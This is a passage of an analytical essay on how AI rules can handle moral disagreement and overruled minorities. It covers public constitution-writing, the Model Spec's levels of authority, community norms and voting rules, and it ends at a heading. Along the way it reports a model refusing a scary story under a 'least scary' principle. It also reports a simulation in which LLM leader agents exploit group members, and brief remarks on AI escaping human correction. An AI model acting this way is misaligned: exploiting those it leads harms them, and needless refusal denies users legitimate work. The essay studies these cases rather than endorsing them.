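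"Extrapolated" means that the AI goes by what each person really wants, which may differ from what they ask for. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so he really wants box B. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky thought it should take much less agreement to stop an action than to approve one.

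Such rules could reduce the number of people overruled in two ways. First, some disputes rest on factual mistakes and would disappear with better information. For example, parents who refuse a vaccine because they think it causes autism want healthy children, and so do the doctors who recommend it. Second, the AI would not take a side in the disputes that remain, so a minority with firm objections could often block a plan.

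Nobody knows how to work out what a group would want if it were wiser, and the group can't check a claim about this. Members of a devout community are likely to feel insulted as well as overruled if they are told that they would give up fasting if they knew more.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that free societies will always contain reasonable people with incompatible religions and philosophies, but that they can support the same basic political principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Protestant might support freedom of religion because he thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because she thinks people should run their own lives. Similarly, a Christian who thinks lying is a sin and a utilitarian who worries about the loss of trust could both accept a rule that a chatbot must never pretend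 to be human.

Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. A group keeps a truce only while fighting would leave it worse off, like the group in the earlier calculation that stayed because a revolt would probably fail. If it grows stronger, it has no reason to stay. A group in an overlapping consensus has its own moral reasons to keep the rules, and these still hold when the balance of power changes. Overlapping consensus is therefore one of the best available explanations of why a group might go on accepting a system in which it often loses.

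An overlapping consensus settles little, though. Rawls applied it to a country's constitution and to questions of basic justice, and left most other decisions to ordinary politics. He also required agreement only from "reasonable" groups, meaning those willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation. A movement that wants to impose its religion by law is not reasonable in this sense, so it is still overruled and may be dangerous.

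Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who applied a similar idea to AI. Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair instead of trying to find the true moral theory. To find such principles, developers have to ask people what they consider fair.

### Writing the rules with the public

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the survey company did not track. They also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because pilots without this filter had produced poor submissions. So the people who knew least about AI had no say, though AI may affect them too.

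Participants used a website called Polis, which showed them short proposals, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They could vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each one. After voting on 30 proposals, or on all of them if there were fewer, they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 to start with, and participants added many more. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, which left 275.

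Software then sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each proposal received a score:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

Multiplying the shares gives each group something close to a veto. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a proposal, about 83% of participants are in favour, but its score is only 0.57. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so this proposal would have failed. A proposal with equal support in the two groups needed about 85% in each.

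The formula blocks many proposals that most people support, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* understates its protection when it objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. The smaller group in the paper has 386 people. If 100 of them reject a proposal and everyone else accepts it, support within their group is 74% and the proposal passes. A religious minority making up a tenth of the participants could therefore lose every vote without the software ever identifying it as a group.

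The researchers took the highest-scoring proposals until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They chose this cut-off partly to make training more likely to work, not because of any view about how much agreement is enough. After merging similar ideas, they had 75 principles. About half of the concepts matched Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

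More than half of the 275 proposals scored below the cut-off. Some were simply unpopular, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". Others divided the two groups, such as a proposal that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and an opposing one that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed, so the constitution contained no rule on which should come first.

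The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The one with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. On political questions, its match with the opinions of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model's. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, which would also have kept it from favouring one side.

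People could also agree on a principle without agreeing on its effects. One of the 75 principles was to choose the response that is "least scary", which sounds harmless. But when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution refused, while the other model wrote one. The principle worked against people who like horror stories, and those who voted for it probably had no idea that it would.

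Anthropic kept its own constitution and added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the version for its Claude 3 models in 2024. Its staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

OpenAI avoided some of the problem with abstract principles by asking people about examples. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, took part in *Collective alignment* (2025). Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English but could give their explanations in their native language. OpenAI chose the prompts, most of which were about matters on which people might reasonably disagree.

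An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Average agreement with the Spec can be 80% even when the same minority keeps disagreeing with it. If agreement means making the same choice between two responses, tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement. The average would be 80% if everyone agreed with the Spec four times in five, or if four-fifths of people agreed with it 87.5% of the time and the other fifth agreed no more often than the coin.

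OpenAI had a researcher read the responses for possible changes, and used AI models to find patterns in the disagreements and test whether new wording would bring the Spec closer to participants' rankings. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), participants supported allowing tailored political content and erotica, but OpenAI adopted neither change. Its reviewers had considered whether permissive rules could enable large-scale manipulation, and the company notes that participants judged examples without weighing risks such as children's safety. These concerns are sensible, but the outcome shows that OpenAI could reject even a popular view after review.

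Unpopular views did not get that far because the project looked for preferences that participants shared. OpenAI left disagreements among participants to future research, acknowledging that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone". It also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public input. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, but people from across the company approve the final version, so the public's role is only advisory.

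### Drafting statements with the dissenters

When people vote on a fixed list of proposals, a dissenter can only vote no. If she can also say what is wrong with a proposal, somebody may be able to rewrite it so that she can accept it.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes an AI mediator that looks for a statement the members of a small group might all endorse. It is called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from open discussion. Each member first writes down their opinion on a political question. The machine drafts several statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to pick a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then write critiques of the winning draft, which the machine uses to revise it.

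Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions.

The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* explains that the system was trained to maximise the group's approval. This could easily have led it to ignore dissenters. If four people out of five want to lower the voting age, a statement that pleases those four may win high overall approval even if it annoys the fifth. But the final statements represented minority views, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)*. The critiques probably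 helped, since they let dissenters explain which part of the draft they couldn't accept.

Endorsing a statement is easier than accepting a decision, though. All five people might sign a text saying that young people deserve a voice and that voters need maturity, but the voting age will still be either 16 or 18. The majority gives up little by including a sentence about the minority's concerns.

Researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, which built the Habermas Machine, ran into this problem when they replaced the people in the discussion with AI agents. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents representing simulated people first drafted rules for large groups of AI systems. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed, though simulated people may be easier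 to please than real ones. To get real disagreement, the researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others.

They then recruited 746 people in the United States and had each of them try three ways of setting such a budget.

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
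| Representative agent | Gave an interview to an AI agent, which then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which set the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants also rated the representative agents as fairer than the single AI, and nearly as fair as taking part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. On the ratings in the table, the agents closed a little over half of the gap.

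AI agents could let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for. But the experiment is weak evidence about people who are overruled, because the other members of each group were AI agents playing invented people, so no participant lost to another human.

In a separate experiment with nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, people got a budget closer to their wishes if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Speaking later also helped, as did having an agent based on Anthropic's Claude instead of one of four other models. This creates a new way to lose, because a community that values modesty and compromise might instruct its agents accordingly and lose repeatedly to groups with pushier ones. One participant in the human study wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

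### Whether dissenters have a reason to accept the result

In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that better consultation won't be enough. They think everyone an AI system affects should have good reason to accept what it does, including when it takes a position on a controversial moral question. They examine crowdsourcing, learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, and conclude that none gives a dissenter such a reason.

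A person overruled by a shared AI system could have two kinds of reason to accept its answer. An epistemic reason would make it likely that the answer is right. A political reason would give her grounds to go along with an answer she thinks is wrong, because it came from a process with the authority to decide. Voters who lose an election usually have a political reason to accept the result. They don't have to believe that the winner is the better candidate, only that the election was fair and that they had a vote in it.

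Preference learning shows why the objection is strong. Suppose a model will not help the woman from the earlier example with her religious fast because most annotators preferred answers that discouraged fasting. The annotators have no special knowledge of when a fast is worthwhile, so their preference gives her little reason to think she is wrong. She also never agreed to let people hired by a company decide the matter for her.

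Collective Constitutional AI does somewhat better on the political side, since each participant had an equal vote and the smaller opinion group could block proposals. But almost everyone who uses the model had no vote. Anthropic also designed the process and was free to ignore the result. OpenAI partly acknowledges this problem in its own project, listing legitimacy as a limitation because people find the automated parts of the process hard to interpret.

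An overlapping consensus would give dissenters a good reason to accept the shared principles, because that reason would come from their own beliefs. It helps less with the controversial decisions that Schuster and Kilov have in mind, where people often share the principles but rank them differently, as with the fast.

The standard is demanding, but elections show that a process can give losers a political reason to accept decisions they oppose. A survey of a thousand people falls far short of an election in this respect. We also can't infer from this how dissenters would feel, since people sometimes accept decisions without a good reason and reject decisions they have good reason to accept.

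### Whether ideal reasoning would bring agreement

The case for a single set of rules would be much stronger if people disagreed mostly because of ignorance, haste and bias. The people overruled would then be those who hadn't yet seen why the rules were right, and there would be fewer of them as everyone learned more.

This view assumes that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would end up with the same beliefs and values. Leibo and colleagues call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and reject it. They think much of the work on AI alignment relies on it, including coherent extrapolated volition. They say some disagreements have persisted through every improvement in education, information and freedom. For example, Christians believe that each person has a soul and Buddhists deny it, and neither seems likely to persuade the other.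 Leibo and colleagues would rather manage such conflicts through institutions and local norms.

A commenter on their essay replied that they had misread Yudkowsky. The commenter wrote that people can have any values and still be rational, and that coherent extrapolated volition is about "acting where human values are coherent", not inventing agreement where none exists.

The critic seems to be right about the definition. An AI that acts only on shared wishes doesn't require people to share all their wishes, just as an overlapping consensus doesn't require a common religion. Leibo and colleagues answered that somebody still has to decide where values are coherent, and will do so from inside a particular culture. People find it hard to tell which of their moral rules are universal and which are local, because both feel binding. A Western engineer might correct for what he regards as bias and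 then find that everyone agrees on individual autonomy. They wrote that this would look the same to someone from another culture as "imposing coherence out of nowhere".

This is a strong objection to any version of the idea that people could build, and the reply did not answer it. But it doesn't show that ideal reasoning would fail to bring agreement. The disagreements that have lasted for centuries were among people with limited time and information, often under pressure from family or church. Nobody has observed ideal conditions, so we can't tell from history what would happen under them.

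For a developer writing rules today, it may not matter much who is right. Even if everyone would eventually agree after reflection, the people who use the system now have not done that reflection and will judge it by the values they already have.

### Questions with no common ground

OpenAI funded ten teams to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Many of them learned that public opinion can change from day to day and struggled to find agreement between polarised groups, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*.

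Protecting more groups makes agreement harder still. The formula in Collective Constitutional AI multiplies a proposal's score by another number below one for every additional group. A proposal that 90% of each group supports passes with two groups, scoring 0.81. It barely passes with three, scoring 0.729, and fails with four. With ten groups, it would need the support of about 97% of each to pass. A developer who kept the same cut-off while protecting many more minorities would be left with a short list of rules that hardly anyone had ever disputed.

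The system still has to respond to questions that its rules don't cover. The Polis participants could not agree on whether individual liberty or the common good comes first, and the resulting constitution left both out. Users will still ask questions that depend on which comes first, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve. Its answers depend on its other training, over which the public had no influence. A proposal that failed for lack of consensus could still shape the model's behaviour if the training data favoured it.

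Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should not act without agreement. This protects people from having a powerful AI reshape their lives against their will, but it favours whoever benefits from the status quo. It also makes little sense for many decisions that shared AI systems make now. If a moderation model takes no action on the passage of scripture condemning homosexuality, the passage stays up, which is what one side wanted.

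Rawls could leave questions that the consensus didn't settle to elections and parliaments, where the losers can try again. An AI company has no parliament, so its staff decide those questions.

A chatbot has more options than a moderation model. It can set out the arguments on both sides, which suits someone who is undecided about fasting but not someone who has already decided to fast and wants to do it safely. Or it can follow each user's values, helping that person with the fast and helping a worried user from another background avoid one. Neither user is overruled, but the same rules no longer apply to both of them on this question.

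## Different norms for different communities

When a chatbot follows each user's values on fasting, nobody has to decide for everyone whether fasting is wise. Developers can therefore overrule fewer people by making fewer decisions that bind everyone, even if people still disagree.

Letting communities set their own norms could reduce the number of people who are overruled. Suppose that 60% of a million people want option A and 40% want option B. If the majority sets a single rule, 400,000 people are overruled. Now suppose the million are split evenly between two communities, with 90% support for A in one and 30% in the other. If each community follows its own majority, 50,000 people are overruled in the first and 150,000 in the second, half as many in total. If each person can choose individually, nobody is overruled.

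Dividing a decision like this never increases the total number of losers, as long as each community follows its majority and nobody minds what the other communities do. But it helps only if like-minded people belong to the same communities. If both communities had split 60 to 40, there would still be 400,000 losers.

Persistent minorities have the most to gain from separate norms. A group that loses ten out of ten decisions under common rules could win all ten in its own community without persuading the majority. Separate norms also make it less important who controls the shared system, because that person or company decides less.

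### Living together without agreeing

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give the fullest version of this view for AI in their appropriateness framework. They reject the idea that ideal reasoning would end moral disagreement, so they plan for permanent disagreement. They think developers should ask "How can we live together?" instead of asking how to align AI with human values.

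*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a society as a group that stays stable because it has ways of resolving conflict, even though its members want different things. Conventions are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. Sanctions are words or actions that show approval or disapproval, such as a frown or a fine. A behaviour becomes a norm when people across a large group conventionally reward it or punish its opposite.

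Communities have explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, and implicit ones that nobody could state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A written constitution can contain only explicit norms, so a model could follow it perfectly and still strike a community as rude.

Institutions such as courts and legislatures deal with the conflicts that remain. Members of opposing parties can disagree about nearly everything and still pass laws, because they follow the same procedures.

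Leibo and colleagues also use the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin and thick morality. Thin morality consists of abstract principles that might apply anywhere, such as preventing harm. Thick morality is a particular culture's detailed understanding of things like honour, duty and piety. Almost everyone accepts the thin principle that people shouldn't harm themselves for no reason. But whether a long fast is pointless harm or an act of devotion is a question of thick morality, and a believer and her doctor may disagree about it.

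Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles. The first, contextual grounding, means giving an AI the information about a situation that a person would have, such as the local culture, people's roles and whether today is a holiday. A model that can't tell a quiet library from a busy casino has to behave as if it were always in the library. A single system for every setting therefore tends to be bland, which disappoints even people in the majority. But the information needed is often personal. Members of a religious minority might get better answers if they told a company about their beliefs, but they might have good historical reasons not to. Leibo and colleagues suggest protections such as processing the data on people's own devices.

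Under community customisation, communities shape the norms of the AI they use, within limits set by the wider society. Under continual adaptation, the AI keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release, as people do. Polycentric governance divides decisions among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each with defined responsibilities, so a group that took control of one of them would still not control the rest. This idea owes much to Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation.

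Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion out of concern about power. They argue that a few companies decide which views their models spread and which they suppress, and that this strengthens institutions that are already influential. They want developers to set norms for particular uses, and contrast an app that advises voters with a character in a video game. They think general principles can fit some uses badly, such as the principle that an AI "should not pretend to know the user personally". That principle is sensible for the voting app, but it would not suit a game character meant to be the player's oldest friend.

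### Peace without consent

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that societies can be stable for less admirable reasons than respect for a fair process. People may obey out of habit or because the state forces them to. Their example of force is the federal government enforcing school desegregation after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Powerful groups may also uphold a system that benefits them while everyone else resents it.

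This weakens the practical argument for separate norms. If force or habit can keep the peace, a majority that cares only about peace doesn't need to let a minority run its own affairs. So a quiet society may also contain many people who have not given losers' consent. A group that complies out of fear is only keeping a truce in Rawls's sense. Habit probably lasts longer than fear, but people have had only a few years to get used to chatbots.

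### One fast and four layers of authority

Leibo and colleagues say that different communities could still use versions of one general model. Its developer would keep basic safety rules in place, and others would adapt the model to their own settings. Suppose a woman uses an assistant like this, provided by her church, to plan a long fast.

| Who decides | What they might choose | What limits them |
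|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model never encourages anyone to starve, and tells users to get help in an emergency | The law |
| Platform, a health app for religious users | It helps adults with long fasts, after asking about pregnancy and diabetes | The developer's safety rules |
| Community, her church | It follows the church calendar and suggests asking a priest about exemptions | The platform's health checks |
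| User | She asks for recipes and wants no further warnings | All the rules above |

Most of this works well. A secular hospital could use the same model with different settings, and neither institution would have to accept the other's view of fasting.

A conflict arises if she wants to stop early but her church has told the assistant to urge everyone to finish. The church can use the assistant to pressure her if its wishes come first, but can only advise her if hers do. Leibo and colleagues want every centre of authority to have a defined role, but they don't say which should prevail here. Somebody has to rank the layers, and a ranking built into the base model applies to every community that uses it. A developer who puts individuals first is therefore taking a side in a long-standing argument between liberal and traditional societies.

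### What developers let others change

The Model Spec that OpenAI published in October 2025 already ranks rules and instructions in five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override rules at the highest level, called root, which mostly forbid things such as helping to build biological weapons. Below them come system rules, which only OpenAI can change, then instructions from developers who build apps on the model, then instructions from users. At the bottom are guidelines, which a model can drop without an explicit request. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask it to swear.

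Defaults such as objectivity are harder to change. OpenAI wants users who prefer a different factual stance to ask for it explicitly, so that the change is visible. It says it prefers to follow people's instructions because judging them by its own view of what is good for society would make it the judge of morality "at a very broad level".

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The new version also has a section on considering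 context and a default about following relevant social norms, which brings it closer to contextual grounding. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 has a similar structure. Operators, the businesses that build on Anthropic's Claude models, can adjust or restrict Claude's defaults and decide how far users may change them. No one can override a short list of hard constraints. Operators also can't turn Claude against users, and Claude should tell users what it won't help with so they can look elsewhere.

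The 2025 Model Spec gives communities no level of authority of their own. The woman's church can set norms for its members only if it builds an app or gets a developer to build one. Otherwise, each member has to give the model the same instructions separately. Governments have more influence because they make the law, and OpenAI promises that localising ChatGPT will never override anything above a guideline except to comply with the law.

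The fixed rules aren't purely thin morality either, because the people who write them are influenced by their own culture. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a root-level section, added in October 2025, that discourages language likely to make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Most people would probably welcome this as protection against harm. But someone who has chosen a solitary life might see it as a view about how people should live, and they couldn't switch the rule off.

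Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the rules directly. The Spec's rules do adapt, since OpenAI revised them at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, but communities don't shape them directly.

### Minorities inside a community

Separate norms can also create losers. In the calculation at the start of this section, the 150,000 people who want A in the second community would have won under a single national rule, but they lose when their community decides for itself. Losing may also be harder within their own community, since its members are their relatives, employers and friends.

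A community's official norms may not represent all its members. Peter and Devlin point out that cultures develop through continual argument among their members. When a church configures an assistant, the settings reflect the views of whoever won the latest argument, and they may make it harder for the other side to reopen it. Leibo and colleagues concede that shared ideas of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

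School desegregation is a strong argument against local control. White majorities in the American South wanted segregated schools, and a general rule imposed from outside protected the Black minority living among them. This shows why a minority might prefer a distant authority to a local one.

Giving users some authority of their own partly protects them. A teenager who disagrees with her church could ask a general chatbot the questions that the church's assistant won't answer, unless her parents control her phone. OpenAI relies on users being able to switch in this way. It gives developers wide latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors, and it notes that anyone can use ChatGPT directly.

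### Practices that outsiders condemn

One reader of the forum version of the 2025 essay liked its vision of many communities living side by side, but thought that some practices are "just moral atrocities full stop". The reader would oppose a community that considered such a practice essential to its culture, and wouldn't seek a compromise.

Leibo and colleagues write that their approach doesn't mean "anything goes". Pluralist societies often depend on shared procedures and on condemning certain extreme acts, such as war crimes. Leibo and colleagues regard these condemnations as principles that people defend to protect coexistence, without claiming that they are timeless truths.

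This is a good reason to stop a community from attacking its neighbours, but a weaker reason to stop it from abusing its own members, because the abuse may not threaten anyone else's peace. If a community wanted its assistant to help parents arrange marriages for 12-year-olds, the main objection would be the harm to the children. OpenAI forbids using its models to help with torture, human trafficking or child abuse, whether or not the practice threatens coexistence, and presents this as a matter of human safety and human rights. Developers who take this approach accept that they will sometimes overrule a whole community, and they should do so in cases like child marriage.

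### Whether people can keep leaders honest by leaving

Spreading authority over many centres helps people only if the centres treat them well. The threat of members leaving might ensure this. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) works out when the threat should be effective, then reports simulations with AI agents.

In the simulated version, an agent working alone loses 1 each round. Agents in a group share that loss equally, but everyone except the leader also loses 0.6 a round by giving up control. A follower therefore does worse in a pair than alone, losing 1.1 a round (0.5 + 0.6), but better in a group of three, losing about 0.93.

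The leader can exploit a member, taking 0.4 from them each round. Members can leave only every five rounds, and after each round there is a 99% chance that the game continues. If an exploited member then leaves for good, the leader pays a larger share of the group's cost from then on. For a group of size m, the leader's expected gain and loss are

$$\text{gain} = 0.4\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^4) \approx 1.96$$

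$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{1}{m-1} - \frac{1}{m}\right)(0.99^5 + 0.99^6 + \dots) \approx \frac{95.1}{m(m-1)}$$

A leader has no incentive to exploit members in a group of seven, where the loss is about 2.26, but does in a group of eight, where it is about 1.70. Large groups are less of a burden on their members, but each member matters less to the leader. If 30 agents all want leaders who have a reason not to exploit them, they need at least five groups.

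The researchers ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Five simulations started with one leader in charge of everyone, and the other five started with every agent alone. Over 20 periods of five rounds each, agents could volunteer to lead, join groups and leave them. Exploited members had to leave but might later get the option to return.

Competing centres formed in every simulation. The researchers called a period polycentric if at least two groups of three to seven members existed at once, and 117 of the 200 periods met this test. The starting point made little difference, with 55 polycentric periods out of 100 after a single leader and 62 out of 100 after independence. But the test is easy to pass, since two groups of three contain only six of the 30 agents. Across all rounds, agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of three to seven. Groups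 often grew too large, with some reaching 14 members, and broke up after their leaders exploited people.

Having several centres did little to protect the members. When agents started alone, leaders took 92% of the gains from cooperation. When one leader started in charge, leaders took 104%, so the other members did worse than if they had worked alone.

The choice of model for the leaders also mattered. The researchers gave 1,988 of the leaders' decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, which started exploiting someone new in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna. When only Sol did so, it mostly explained that new or returning members would replace anyone who left, while Luna mostly mentioned the lasting harm of losing members. These explanations may not be the real causes of the models' choices, but Sol's reasoning identifies a weakness in exit as a punishment, since it hurts only a leader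 who can't find replacements.

The agents had no religion or culture, so the simulations can't show whether communities with different values would live together peacefully. But they give a reason to doubt that exit restrains a large AI company. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users would lose little if a small religious community left. The formula exaggerates how little, since real companies earn money from individual users. A small community would have more influence if it left along with many others. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that collective exit, auditing and legal penalties could all make leaders of larger groups behave better.

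### AI that nobody can punish

In the appropriateness framework, people maintain norms by rewarding and punishing behaviour. A very powerful AI might manipulate their feedback or ignore it. Leibo and colleagues say designers should build decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. That would solve the problem, but they don't explain how to build it. They also think that stopping any person, company or AI from gaining overwhelming power is more promising than removing the desire for power from every AI.

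One commenter on the forum version expected humanity to lose control of AI within about a decade and complained that "how to make chatbots polite" missed the point. Leibo and colleagues replied that rudeness is just a common example of inappropriate behaviour today. They expect the possible harm to grow enormously as people give AI systems more authority, and think the lessons from moderating chatbots will still apply. They conceded that a passage about the future in their 2024 paper didn't really follow from the theory.

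The reply is reasonable for AI systems that people can still correct. For one that people can't correct, another commenter suggested that making it follow human norms might not differ much from giving it a bare minimum of human values, such as not killing people. The response to this suggestion discussed how people acquire their preferences and didn't settle the matter. The commenter seems to be right, because an AI that no community could punish would need to follow some norms for reasons of its own, and its developers would have to choose those norms for every community.

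### Decisions that communities cannot make separately

People often mind what other communities do, and sometimes they have to live with the results. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Suppose the bakery takes orders through an AI assistant, and the baker wants it to decline the couple's order. The couple don't belong to his church. OpenAI's ranking of instructions would still put the baker's above theirs, because he is the developer and they are users, unless the law or a higher rule prevented it. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", but it is unclear whether one bakery's refusal would count.

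Leibo and colleagues deliberately chose a contested case. They argue that a healthy society often has to manage such claims through courts, legislatures, negotiation and compromise rather than simply reject them. They don't say whether the baker or the couple should win, but one of them loses whatever a court decides. When a similar case reached the US Supreme Court in 2018, the baker won because state officials had shown hostility to his religion, and the court left the general question open.

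Some shared decisions can partly vary between communities. A platform could show a passage of scripture condemning homosexuality in one group and hide it in another, although the people it condemns may object to anyone seeing it. Other decisions have to be the same for everyone. A hospital that uses AI to rank patients for transplants needs one ranking, and a city's police can't apply a different model to each faith. The base model's safety rules also can't vary, or a dangerous user could join the most permissive community.

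These indivisible decisions often have the highest stakes. A persistent minority could have its own chatbot, with its own calendar and view of fasting, and still lose every time the whole society had to choose.

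## A guaranteed share of decisions for every group over time

When a hospital or a police force needs one rule for everybody, some group has to lose, but it doesn't have to be the same group every time. A persistent minority might put up with common rules it can't change or escape if it knew some decisions would go its way.

Guaranteeing every group a share of decisions over time requires less of people than consensus does, since nobody has to change their mind or find the other side reasonable. It also gives the minority something to lose by walking out. In the earlier compliance calculation, a group did better by staying once its chance of winning later rounds passed about 22%. A group can also count its wins to check whether the others are keeping the bargain, which is much easier than judging whether a company has taken its concerns seriously.

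### Shifting majorities

In many democracies, most people win sometimes without anybody arranging it. Nicholas Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, explained why this matters by comparing two theories. Pluralists thought a democracy was stable when loyalties cut across one another, so that opponents on one issue are allies on the next. Social choice theorists had found that the same pattern makes majority voting unstable, because some new majority can usually form to overturn any outcome. Miller suggested that unstable outcomes may help keep the political system stable. Grofman and Uhlaner, who restate his claim, define the system's stability as a general willingness to accept the basic "rules of the game", which is close to losers' consent.

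Suppose three groups of equal size share an AI tutor in their schools. A devout group wants it to schedule lessons around religious holidays, and a second group wants it to teach in their own language. Each mildly opposes the other's request but cares more about getting its own. The third group opposes both. If they vote on one request at a time, both fail by two groups to one. But the first two groups can win by voting for both requests together. The third group can then offer to keep the holiday scheduling if the devout group helps it end the language lessons. After that, the language speakers have no reason to keep supporting the holiday scheduling, so they help the third group end it, and neither request is met.

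Every group has now been on a winning side, and each defeat left the losers with somebody to bargain with. Miller (1992) proved in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* that when majority preferences form a cycle like this, no voter can lose every comparison. If one did, the majority's ranking would be the exact reverse of hers, so it couldn't be a cycle, because one person's ranking can't be circular.

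The bargaining works only if different issues divide people differently. When two issues each split people 60 to 40 independently, 36% win both, 16% lose both, and 48% win one and lose one. The 16% can build a majority if just over seven in ten of those with one win and one loss care more about the issue they are losing. When the same 60% win both issues, the other 40% have nobody to recruit. Miller's argument explains well why most losers stay, but it gives a persistent minority, the group most likely to want to leave, no reason to stay.

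Shifting majorities can also distribute wins badly. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) gives an example with five voters and three issues. A different majority decides each issue, but two people win every vote and the other three each lose two out of three, so most voters lose most of the time.

Users of a shared AI system can't even count on bargaining, because preference learning collects judgements on one pair of answers at a time. An annotator therefore can't offer support on one question in exchange for someone else's support on another.

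### Taking turns and sharing power

The American legal scholar Lani Guinier thought people should arrange the turns deliberately. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), she describes a children's magazine that asked readers what a group should play if four children raised their hands for tag and two for hide-and-seek. The expected answer was tag. Her four-year-old son said they would play both, tag first and then hide-and-seek.

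Guinier's main concern was Black voters in places where a white majority voted as a bloc and won everything. She argued that a majority earns the right to rule partly because its members might be in the minority next time, and that a majority without that worry has no reason to restrain itself. One of her remedies was cumulative voting, in which each person has several votes and can give them all to one candidate. A minority that concentrates its votes can then win a seat without persuading anyone else.

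Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-American political scientist, studied power-sharing between communities. Dutch Catholics, Protestants and secular groups once had their own schools, newspapers and unions, yet the country stayed peaceful. He credited their leaders, who governed in broad coalitions and divided public money and posts roughly in proportion to each community's size. The leaders also let each community run its own affairs and veto decisions that affected its vital interests.

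Unlike a turn at deciding, a veto lets a group stop things but not obtain them. For decades, Southern senators in the United States used the filibuster, a procedural near-veto, to block civil rights laws. A guaranteed share of decisions gives no group that power, because every group has to accept some defeats.

### Voting rules that remember

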